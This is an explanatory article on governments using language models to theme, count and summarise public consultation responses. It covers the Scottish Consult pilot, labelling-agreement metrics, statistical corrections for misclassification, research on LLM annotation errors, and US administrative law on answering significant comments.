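# When Institutions Use AI to Count and Summarise Public Input Instead of Reading It

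## How institutions turn public input into themes, counts and summaries

In a public consultation, a public body invites anyone to send views on a proposal, then decides what to do. Governments, regulators and city councils consult before they settle a policy, and some AI companies now ask the public how their models should behave. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, put the number of UK government consultations at around 600 a year, some with more than 100,000 responses.

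To make use of so much text, officials draw up a list of themes (short labels for points that several responses make, such as "cost to small firms") and mark which themes each response contains. They then count the marks and write a summary for whoever makes the decision. Institutions increasingly use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sort the responses and sometimes to summarise them. Critics ask what information this step loses and whether a decision based on the counts is still legitimate. Defenders reply that officials rarely read everything before AI was available, and that a machine can at least process every response.

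### The route of one response

In January 2025 the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for injured people, answered a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox, fillers and laser hair removal. The government proposed dividing the procedures into three groups. Practitioners could offer Group 1 procedures in premises with a council licence. Group 2 procedures would require a clinic regulated by Healthcare Improvement Scotland and supervision by a healthcare professional. Only healthcare professionals could carry out Group 3 procedures. Question 4 asked for comments on the grouping.

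Like many other responses, APIL's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2025) says that only qualified healthcare professionals should perform the higher-risk procedures. It also describes a client who suffered burns from laser hair removal, a Group 1 procedure, and whose claim failed because the clinic lacked adequate indemnity cover. Under question 8, APIL adds that public liability insurance does not usually cover the risk of the treatment itself, so a clinic can be insured and still have no cover for a botched procedure.

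The Scottish Government's consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures was the first live consultation to use Consult, a sorting tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI. The published analysis, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, reports replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. The form asked respondents about their connection to the industry and offered three answers: none, work in a regulated or medical setting, or work in an unregulated one. The closest answer for a lawyer who brings claims against clinics is "none", which 1,226 respondents chose. Before sharing the text, officials deleted identifying details from the free-text answers and withheld each respondent's name, business name and connection to the sector, which they kept themselves. That protects privacy, but it also means that the tool sorts a remark about indemnity cover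 without any record that the writer handles such claims for a living.

**Removal of duplicates.** The cosmetics consultation attracted no apparent campaign, and most responses were unique. Analysts working on the Scottish Government's *Long term conditions framework* found that 12 respondents had each submitted duplicates among the 384 responses. They deleted identical copies and merged similar ones into a composite, which kept the content without giving it extra weight. Mass comment campaigns, in which many people send the same or nearly the same text, are harder to handle. For *Better consultations, better evidence*, Colson and Geeson (2017) interviewed eleven civil servants, a contractor and ten outside respondents for the UK medicines regulator. They found that some teams read a campaign's standard text once and record the number of copies, while others read every copy in case a sender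 has edited it. Reading the text only once is quicker but can miss these edits.

**Theme generation.** DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists the steps. The model adds background to the consultation question, labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing, extracts topics from batches of responses, merges overlapping topics, and rewords them neutrally. The neutral wording puts opposite opinions under one heading. In the cosmetics consultation, one of the most common themes concerned the need "(or not)" for qualified healthcare professionals, and a reader who sees only the theme's total cannot tell how many people were on each side.

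Scottish officials cut the tool's long list to a short one. They added, split and combined themes, and sometimes kept a less common theme because they thought it important. The final list for each question had 10 to 18 themes.

**Theme mapping.** The model next takes the responses one at a time and marks which of the listed themes each contains. NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency, includes a template for people doing this work in its *Methodology for analysing consultation responses* (2025). The template has one row per response and one column per code, with a "1" wherever the code appears. In a table like this, APIL's answer to question 4, which describes injuries from nine treatments, becomes a row of ones and blanks. The government has not published the labels it gave to individual responses, but marks for healthcare professionals, training and public safety would fit. The uninsured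 clinic gets a mark only if the list has a column for it. Consult also has an "Other" label, which records that a response contains something off the list but not what it is.

APIL's distinction between two sorts of insurance met another obstacle because Question 8 was a set of tick-boxes and Consult worked on the free-text questions. In the findings chapter of *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, the government reports that 85% of respondents strongly agreed with mandatory insurance and indemnity in licensed premises. The passage on standards does not address the useful part of APIL's comment, which was about what the insurance must cover.

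The institution counts the responses with a given theme by adding up that theme's column. The totals don't show which points appeared together in one response, or which point was the reason for another. Makinson and colleagues treat the order of the themes as more important than the totals. They would worry if the top theme fell to third place, but much less if its count were 220 instead of 300.

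**Summary and briefing.** Officials wrote up the counts in a long findings chapter, together with points from letters and meetings. The consultation's web page, Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2025), summarises the 2,207 responses in three paragraphs under the heading "You said", and none of them mentions insurance. Ministers and senior officials usually see something longer than those paragraphs but shorter than the chapter. Colson and Geeson found that most policy leads work from a written summary and a grid with two or three lines on each response, and that their teams pull out responses with relevant evidence for discussion. A line about an uninsured clinic could be kept in such a grid if the official writing the entry chose to include it.

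### Counting before language models

Institutions were making tables of themes long before they had AI tools. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the usual human method, thematic analysis. Researchers read a sample of responses, attach descriptive codes to passages, and group the codes into broader themes to form a codebook. The department's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses. Some researchers keep reading until new responses stop yielding new themes, a point they call saturation. A team then learns the codebook and marks the themes in each remaining response, producing a table of how often each theme appears.

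A point that appears in only one response is unlikely to shape such a codebook. With a random sample of 200 from 2,207 responses, any given response has about a 9% chance of being included. Officials often hired contractors to read the responses, which DSIT says can cost millions of pounds a year. For the largest consultations, analysts sometimes coded only a sample.

Some of the new tools are designed to copy the format of the old output. In the London borough of Lambeth, officers used to assign responses to topics one by one. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* describes the council's language-model tool, which returns topics, subtopics, sentiment and short summaries in the spreadsheet format those officers already used.

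The number of responses that a person reads varies. In the Scottish pilot, a member of staff read every response and corrected the labels. A UK government press release of May 2025, *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, announced that Consult would "soon" handle major consultations without officials reviewing each response, though they would still check the themes and could search the sorted text. The Department for Transport has gone further by making partial reading part of its written method. Its reviewers read a random sample to check the list of themes and later look for quotations for the report, but a formal check of the mapping is optional.

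The machine processes every response at both stages, which human teams did not always do. The department's tool also searches for what its makers call "golden insights", rare themes that only a few people mention but that matter for the policy. Such a search ought to catch something like an uninsured clinic. So fewer people read the responses, but more of the text goes through some kind of analysis. Whether that is a worthwhile trade-off depends partly on how well the machine labels the responses.

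### Measuring agreement between labels

Evaluators usually test a tool by comparing its labels with a person's. Suppose a reviewer assigns a response two themes, A ("only healthcare professionals should do this") and C ("clinics lack proper insurance"), and the tool assigns it only A.

- Precision is the share of the machine's labels that the reviewer also gave. Here it is 1 out of 1, or 1.
- Recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the machine found. Here it is 1 out of 2, or 0.5.
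- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that falls towards the lower value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3

Evaluators calculate this for each response and average the results. They can also compare two lists of themes in the same way. Recall is then the share of the human team's themes that the machine also produced.

The score would still be 2/3 if the machine had found C and missed A. F1 gives every theme the same weight, regardless of how many people raised it or whether it would have changed the policy. It also treats the reviewer's labels as correct, although Makinson and colleagues concede that this isn't guaranteed. And if the list has no theme for insurance, missing a point about insurance doesn't lower the machine's score unless the reviewer marks the response "Other".

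Cohen's kappa measures how far the two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce, without assuming that either one's labels are correct. If p is the share of decisions on which they agree and e is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p − e) ÷ (1 − e). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

If two labellers each mark a theme in 10 of 100 responses and coincide on 5, they also agree that 85 responses lack it, so p is 0.90. Two people who each marked 10 responses at random would still agree on about 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), nearly always because neither had marked the response. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The F1 score for the same labels is 0.5.

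Most themes are absent from most responses, so high raw agreement between labellers is easy to reach and should be reported with a second figure, such as kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. The Department for Transport objects that kappa penalises rare labels and assumes that uncertain labellers guess at random, which professionals seldom do. Scales for interpreting kappa also differ, so a value of 0.7 is "substantial" agreement on one scale the department cites and "moderate" on another.

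### Consultation, vote and survey

Even if every label were correct, it would still be unclear what the counts represent. In a vote, eligible people choose among fixed options, and a rule agreed beforehand turns the totals into an outcome. In a representative survey, researchers select the participants, often at random, so that a modest number of answers can stand for a whole population. In a consultation, respondents choose themselves, and no agreed rule turns their answers into an outcome. Scottish Government guidance therefore states that a consultation cannot show how much public support a proposal has. *Public consultations are vital*, by Ipsos, a polling company that sells representative surveys, also warns that people and campaign groups with strong views are over-represented.

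About two in five respondents to the cosmetics consultation worked in the industry or spoke for those who did. On average across the injectable procedures in Group 2, 75% of those from regulated or medical settings wanted to reserve the procedures for healthcare professionals, compared with 29% of those from unregulated settings. The overall percentage therefore depends on how many people responded from each setting.

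The Department for Transport advises its analysts to write "a dominant view was" rather than give an exact percentage. Its tool does attach a confidence interval to each count, by drawing 1,000 new samples from the labelled responses and measuring how much the share varies. The interval shows how much the figure might change with a different but comparable set of respondents, but it cannot correct for the people who never replied.

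If the count does not measure public opinion, a response must have some other value. It may give officials facts, arguments or experience they lack. It may also make a claim to be heard, simply because the decision affects the person who wrote it. Colson and Geeson found that civil servants wanted evidence, and held that one response with new evidence could have more effect than a hundred objections without any. They also found that outside respondents often saw the process as a democratic exercise in which the people affected could voice a view.

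The proposals for electrocautery, which uses heat to treat the skin, show that counts and written comments can support different decisions. The Scottish Government had proposed to reserve the procedure for healthcare professionals, and 58% of respondents agreed, while 22% preferred licensed premises. Practitioners pointed out, in free-text responses and at events with officials, that it closely resembles electrolysis, which Scottish councils already license. The government then moved electrocautery to the licensed group in its revised proposals, although following the majority would have kept it reserved for healthcare professionals. Because officials also heard the argument at the events, the change can't be credited to the written responses alone.

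In a similar case, APIL wanted practitioners of Group 1 procedures to hold a licence even inside regulated clinics. The government planned to exempt practitioners in these clinics, which 1,264 respondents opposed and 622 supported. It kept the exemption, saying that existing rules already oblige the clinics to employ qualified staff and that a licence would duplicate oversight. Publishing these reasons was one way to answer the majority's claim to be heard, and a count could not have supplied them.

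## What a count leaves out, shown with simple mathematics

Imagine that a transport ministry consults on a new safety gate for railway platforms and receives 10,000 responses, of which 6,200 support the gate and 3,800 oppose it. One of the opponents is a maintenance engineer who writes that the gate locks shut when the power fails, so passengers could not escape a fire. The minister's briefing gives 62% support and 38% opposition, just as it would if the engineer had opposed the gate without mentioning this potentially fatal fault.

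Whether the count is an adequate summary depends on what the ministry wants to know. Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* for an unknown quantity if someone who has the summary can learn nothing more about that quantity from the rest of the data. Someone who tosses a coin 100 times to learn whether it is biased needs only the number of heads, because the order of the results adds no information about the bias. Formally, a summary T of the full data X is sufficient for an unknown θ when the probability of X given T does not depend on θ.

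If θ is the share of respondents who support the gate, the count is sufficient because it gives that share directly. But it is not sufficient if θ is whether the gate has a fault that makes it lock shut, because even with the totals fixed at 6,200 and 3,800, an engineer's warning is far more likely to appear in the texts if the fault exists than if it doesn't.

Nobody can recover the warning from the totals afterwards. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this general. If someone works out T from X alone, then

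I(θ; T) ≤ I(θ; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal only if T is sufficient. The inequality applies to a civil servant who writes a briefing from a table of themes, and equally to a language model that does so. The model may have learned in training that gates of this type sometimes jam, but then the information comes from its training data and the engineer's response has contributed nothing.

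In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell extended the idea to decisions by comparing sources of information about an unknown. One source is a "garbling" of another if somebody could produce it from the other without learning anything more about the unknown, for instance by adding up, deleting or scrambling the data. The count is a garbling of the texts. Blackwell proved that a person who makes the best use of their information does at least as well on average with the original as with the garbling, whatever the decision and whatever they value.

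An example with invented figures shows the size of the loss. Suppose the ministry initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the gate has a fatal fault. Installing a sound gate is worth 10, installing a faulty one is worth −200, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the gate is faulty, there is a 50% chance that at least one respondent warns of the fault. If it is sound, there is a 1% chance that someone mistakenly warns of one. With only the count, the ministry's best choice is to install the gate, for an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8. With the texts, it can cancel whenever there is a warning, because the chance of a fault is then about 50%. This raises the expected value to 0.9702 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.7, where 0.9702 is the chance of a sound gate and no warning, and 0.01 is the chance of a faulty gate and no warning.

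The count is as useful as the texts only when it includes everything that matters to the decision. If the ministry had asked which of two colours to paint the gate, and had promised to follow the majority, the totals would be enough. A table with a column for "reports a danger to life" would also have worked in the gate case, because an official who saw even one mark in that column would have read the response.

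### Comparing the count with what officials read

Blackwell's theorem compares the count with the full texts, but defenders of AI tools can fairly reply that no official reads 10,000 full texts with even attention. An official who reads 200 of them at random, or skims all 10,000 while tired, is also working from a garbling of the whole set. The practical choice is therefore between one garbling and another. Usually neither can be produced from the other, so the theorem does not rank them, and each is better for some decisions.

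In the gate example, an official who reads 200 of the 10,000 responses has a 2% chance of seeing the engineer's warning, which raises the expected value only from 5.80 to 5.84. A tool that processes all 10,000 and passes such a warning to an official four times out of five raises the value to 7.32, assuming false alarms only take up reading time. A tool that reports only the split between support and opposition leaves the value at 5.80, slightly worse than reading the 200. But that tool is much better for measuring support among respondents, because a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

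The mathematics is a reason to check the responses for anything that could change the decision before reducing them to a few totals, but it is not a reason to avoid using a machine.

### When reasons and conclusions point in opposite directions

Counting loses some information even when every label is right and the list of themes is complete. Suppose a council asks whether to close a street to cars, and everyone agrees that it should only if closing it would prevent accidents and still allow deliveries to shops. Three groups of equal size respond.

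| Group | Closure would prevent accidents | Shops would still get deliveries | Close the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopkeepers | Yes | No | No |
| Drivers | No | Yes | No |
| Share answering yes | 67% | 67% | 33% |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for closing the street, but a majority also opposes closing it, even though every respondent is consistent and the counts are correct. The council will close the street if it follows the majority on the reasons, and leave it open if it follows the majority on the conclusion.

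Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied it as the "discursive dilemma". In 2002 they proved that no rule for combining judgements can always give a complete and consistent result if it allows people to hold any consistent set of views, gives each person the same weight and treats every proposition in the same way. The council therefore has to decide whether reasons or conclusions take priority. If it publishes only one of the two counts, readers won't know that it made a choice.

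Readers may not be able to tell from the totals for the reasons that there is a conflict. If the same two-thirds of respondents had accepted both reasons, each total would still be 67%, but 67% would want the closure. In general, if shares a and b of respondents accept two reasons, the share who accept both is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). So when each reason has a total of 67%, support for the closure could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

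Analysts can avoid this loss with little extra work. Theme mapping already produces a row for each response, so they can count combinations of themes as well as single ones. But they can't recover a view that a respondent left out. A shopkeeper who writes only about deliveries may also think that the closure would prevent accidents, so a blank in the accidents column doesn't show that the respondent disagrees.

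### When large numbers are evidence

A count can also be evidence about the facts. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that votes on a question with one correct answer. Each member votes independently and has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.55, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 1,001 about 99.9%. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. With p = 0.45, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

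Public consultations often break these assumptions. If 600 of 1,001 respondents send one organiser's letter without forming their own judgement, the organiser decides the majority, and the chance that the majority is right falls from 99.9% to 55%. Some senders think about the letter before they sign it, so a campaign may represent more than one independent judgement, but nobody can work out how many from the number of copies.

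Self-selection is a different problem, because people who stand to lose from a proposal have more reason to reply, and they may share the same interests, newspapers and mistakes. If so, their answers are not independent, and p may be lower among those who reply than in the population. Condorcet also had in mind questions with a correct answer, such as whether the gate jams. Many consultation questions have no correct answer of that kind, for example whether a quiet street matters more than a parking space.

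Respondents also differ in how much they know. If they judge independently and each option is equally likely to be right beforehand, the most accurate rule weights each person by ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person is right. An engineer who is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.6 and someone who is right 55% of the time gets 0.2, so the engineer outweighs 22 such people who all disagree with her. Someone who is only guessing has p = 0.5 and a weight of zero, so the engineer should outweigh any number of guessers on the question of the lock.

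A count is useful when many people have separate experience of the same thing. If 40 passengers at different stations report that the gate jammed on them, their reports are much stronger evidence than one report would be, but 40 copies of one passenger's letter add little to the original.

### How labelling errors distort a count

All of this assumes that the labels are right. When a machine makes mistakes, the count changes in a way that depends on how common the theme is. Sensitivity is another name for recall: the share of responses containing a theme that the machine marks. Specificity is the share of responses without the theme that the machine correctly leaves unmarked. If p is now the true share of responses with the theme, then

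observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Take a machine with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and give it 10,000 responses.

| Responses that contain the theme | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 297 | 3.8% |
| 1,300 (13%) | 1,040 | 261 | 13.0% |
| 4,000 (40%) | 3,200 | 180 | 33.8% |

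The machine makes rare themes look more common and common themes look rarer. If nobody raises a theme, the machine still labels 3% of responses with it. When 1% of respondents raise a theme, the reported share is almost four times too high, and nearly four in five of the responses labelled with the theme do not contain it. An official who reads a few of these responses might reasonably conclude that the theme is worthless and delete it. The same machine has an F1 score of about 0.34 for the theme at 1% and 0.87 for the theme at 40%.

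The error rates above are invented but realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. In a check on 164 pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. At those rates, a true share of 1% would be counted as 4.0%.

Some tools err in the other direction and miss most of what they are meant to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines language models that check automated customer agents' conversations for defects, with a sensitivity of roughly 0.2. It concludes that a defect rate near zero from such a checker is uninformative about the true rate. If a consultation tool with the same weakness reported that no respondent mentioned a danger to life, the ministry would learn very little about whether anyone had.

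Makinson and colleagues care more about the order of the themes than the totals, and that order doesn't change if the error rates are the same for every theme. But a machine may recognise "cost" more easily than "loss of dignity". Suppose 20% of responses contain a theme that the machine detects with a sensitivity of 0.60, and 15% contain one that it detects with a sensitivity of 0.95. If the specificity is 0.97 for both, the machine reports the more common theme in 14.4% of responses and the less common one in 16.8%, which reverses their order.

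### Correcting the total

If the error rates are known, anyone can turn the formula round:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the rare theme this gives (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ 0.77 = 0.01, and for the common one (0.338 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ 0.77 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen (1978) introduced the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* for medical tests, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to labels from language models.

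For rare themes, the correction is sensitive to small changes in specificity. If the specificity is really 0.98, an observed 3.77% corresponds to a true share of 2.3%. If it is 0.96, the corrected share is −0.3%, which is impossible, so the error rates don't fit the data. The same changes shift the estimate for the theme at 40% by less than one percentage point.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a health survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, and adjusting for these values lowers the figure to 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, larger than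 the figure itself.

Measuring error rates once and reusing them elsewhere is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with models that graded other models' answers to exam questions. The correction divides by J, the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1, so when J is small, small errors in the rates become large errors in the result. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct both, the comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A ministry would run a similar risk if it measured a tool's error rates on letters from organisations and applied them to replies from individuals.

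**Prediction-powered inference.** A more robust method needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the responses by hand, and analysts use it to measure how far the machine's total is off. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

estimated share = machine's share − average of (machine label − hand label) in the sample

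Suppose officials label 400 of the 10,000 responses and find the theme in 160 of them, or 40%. The machine found it in 135 of the same 400, or 33.75%, and in 33.8% of the other 9,600. The machine's figure for the 400 is about 6.25 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 33.8 + 6.25, or about 40%. Using the machine's labels as well as the 400 hand labels reduces the margin of error from nearly 5 points to roughly 3.

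*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and showed that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the machine. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the method is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction. It still needs a random sample and correct hand labels.

For the theme at 1%, however, this simple version raises the standard error from 0.5 points with hand labels alone to 0.9, because the machine makes so many false marks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a refined version that multiplies the machine's contribution by a weight. A well-chosen weight makes the result at least as precise as hand labels alone, but here the best weight is about 0.2 and the gain is tiny.

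**Design-based supervised learning.** Officials often want to compare groups, for example to learn whether organisations raised cost more often than individuals did. Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for analyses of this kind. People again label a sample by hand, and each response in the sample gets a corrected value:

corrected value = machine label + (hand label − machine label) ÷ chance of selection

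Responses outside the sample keep the machine's label. If officials check 400 of 10,000 responses, each has a 0.04 chance of selection, so each mistake they find counts 25 times to account for similar mistakes among the responses nobody checked. The analyst then uses the corrected values in place of the labels. Officials may check a larger share of some types of response than others, provided that they record each response's chance of selection and that no response has a chance of zero.

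Egami and colleagues note that the method depends on accurate hand labels and does not suit tasks that require the right label for each document. Finding the engineer's warning is such a task. If the machine overlooks the warning and it is not among the 400 responses that officials check, the ministry won't know about the lock, even if the corrected totals are very accurate.

### How often wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

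*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how labelling errors affect research findings. The title refers to "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A researcher who uses a language model can do the same by switching models or rewording the instructions.

The team took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with texts such as tweets, party manifestos and open-ended survey answers. They had 18 models label the texts, using several sets of instructions for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the models'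 labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed 32% and reversed the direction of another 4%. The study's overall error rate, which weights the two types of case equally, was 31% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the smallest models, and 53% for random labels.

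These errors occurred even when the F1 score was high. In one task, a model and prompt with a score of 0.96 led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. Errors were most frequent when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, and the wording of the instructions explained very little of the variation in errors. But someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by trying different models and instructions. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

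Baumann and colleagues also tested the corrections. When they mixed hand labels with uncorrected machine labels, the rate of false findings stayed at 30% to 38%. With only 100 hand labels, a method related to design-based supervised learning reduced that rate to the intended 5%, but the corrections raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 hand labels and no machine labels gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

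These figures do not transfer directly to a consultation. A plain total of responses is less sensitive to error than a test for a difference between groups, although a ministry makes that kind of comparison when it reports that businesses and residents raised different concerns. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The team removed texts on which human labellers disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct.

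Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found similar effects with eight models, some newer than those in Baumann's study. In a trial of reading lessons in 30 American primary schools, the measured effect on pupils' writing was 0.44 when people marked the essays and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models marked them. In a second study, on whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, two of the eight models reversed the original finding.

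Yang and Wang use a simulation to show why a labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the resulting estimate. When a labeller was right 85% of the time and made random mistakes, a true effect of 1.0 was estimated as 0.62. Another labeller was right about 94% of the time but made most of its mistakes in one of the two groups, and the estimate fell to 0.37. In a consultation, a tool that is accurate overall could still do harm if it often misreads people who write in a second language. The direction of the mistakes also varies between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that some models lean towards neutral labels, which can make public opinion look more moderate than it is, and warns that changing models halfway through a project could reverse its conclusion.

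The best evidence on the other side is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and labelled the same texts themselves. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the seven clearer tasks, the researchers averaged 0.61 with each other, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the seven harder tasks, the researchers averaged only 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Models and researchers also tended to disagree about the same texts.

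Nakamura and colleagues infer that many apparent machine errors result from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. When they rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved. The human benchmark was low because the three human labellers had no joint training and did not discuss difficult cases. Equal agreement also does not resolve the issue Yang and Wang raise, because two labellers can agree with a human equally often but make their mistakes in different groups. Still, the results weaken any argument that assumes a careful human reader would have produced the one correct count.

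Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 3,000 of 10,000 responses clearly contain a theme and another 800 could reasonably be read either way, the share lies between 30% and 38%. Analysts can find the doubtful responses without reading everything by running several models and checking where their classifications differ. Several models can also make the same mistake, so the researchers have people judge a random subset and use the results to adjust the range.

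## What the law says about who must read and answer comments

A US agency's legal duties depend far more on what comments argue than on how many people sent them, so knowing the exact share of comments that contain a theme does little to help the agency meet those duties. Most federal rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the agency must let interested people submit "data, views, or arguments", consider "the relevant matter presented", and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose.

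As of early December 2026, no court in the United States, Britain or Australia appears to have ruled on whether a public body may rely on a language model to read responses for it. Lawyers therefore argue from older cases about human staff.

### Why one comment can matter more than a million

The APA does not mention replies to comments. Courts developed the duty to answer them because a judge reviewing a rule needs to see how the agency dealt with objections to it. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments", and lawyers now cite this as the standard statement of the duty. The case was about whether an agency needs a comment period before it changes its interpretation of an existing rule. The Court held that it does not.

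No sharp test determines whether a comment is significant. Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, cites the description used by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. Under that description, a significant comment raises a relevant point that would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it, or that casts doubt on whether the agency's position is reasonable. A purely speculative point, with no facts or policy grounds behind it, does not qualify.

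A court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" action. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency acts arbitrarily if, among other things, it entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem or explains its decision in a way that contradicts the evidence. The road safety regulator had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could detach, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

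An unanswered comment can lead a court to block a rule. *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) concerned a Food and Drug Administration rule that required fish smokers to heat their fish to a set temperature to prevent botulism. People in the trade commented that the treatment would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. The agency never addressed this objection, and an appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a company that smoked whitefish. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan for 23 states while litigation continued. It thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to comments asking whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out.

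A million copies of a letter that says only "withdraw this rule" contain no point of this kind, and the agency can deal with them in a sentence. If the letter makes a significant argument, the agency must answer it, but only once. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the APA does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments at all, though whether volume should matter morally is a separate question.

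If the platform gate in the earlier example were a proposed US rule, the agency would have to respond to the engineer's warning about the lock, even if nobody else mentioned it. For an agency that uses AI, the tool's recall on significant comments therefore matters more than an F1 score averaged over all themes. Suppose that 50 significant points each appear in only one comment, and that the tool has a 95% chance of catching each point, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 50 is about 8%. With a 99% chance for each, it is still only about 61%.

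Those figures apply equally to a human team with the same recall. They overstate the danger in a typical rulemaking because several commenters often make the same important point, and organisations that may sue have a strong incentive to make theirs easy to find. A missed comment does not automatically invalidate a rule, because the APA requires courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial.

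The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that recommends procedural improvements to other agencies. Its 2011 recommendation, *Legal Considerations in e-Rulemaking*, encourages agencies to consider using reliable software to organise and review comments. ACUS reads the APA as requiring agencies to consider every comment, but not as requiring a person to read each of many "identical or nearly identical" comments.

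Two comments could be "nearly identical" and still differ in the part that is significant, such as a paragraph that one sender adds to a campaign letter. In its recommendation on mass comments, published in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), ACUS asked for a shared tool to group duplicates and for search functions that pick out each comment's unique content. It said that an agency that posts only one copy online should explain this and include all the copies in its published total. ACUS took no position on what weight, if any, the number of supporters should have. Its recommendations are not binding.

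### Who has to do the reading

The leading American case on delegated reading, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), is older than the APA. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this were true because, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear."

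The Court used "hear" to mean that the official who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it. An examiner could take the evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, so the Secretary did not have to sit in the room or study every page alone.

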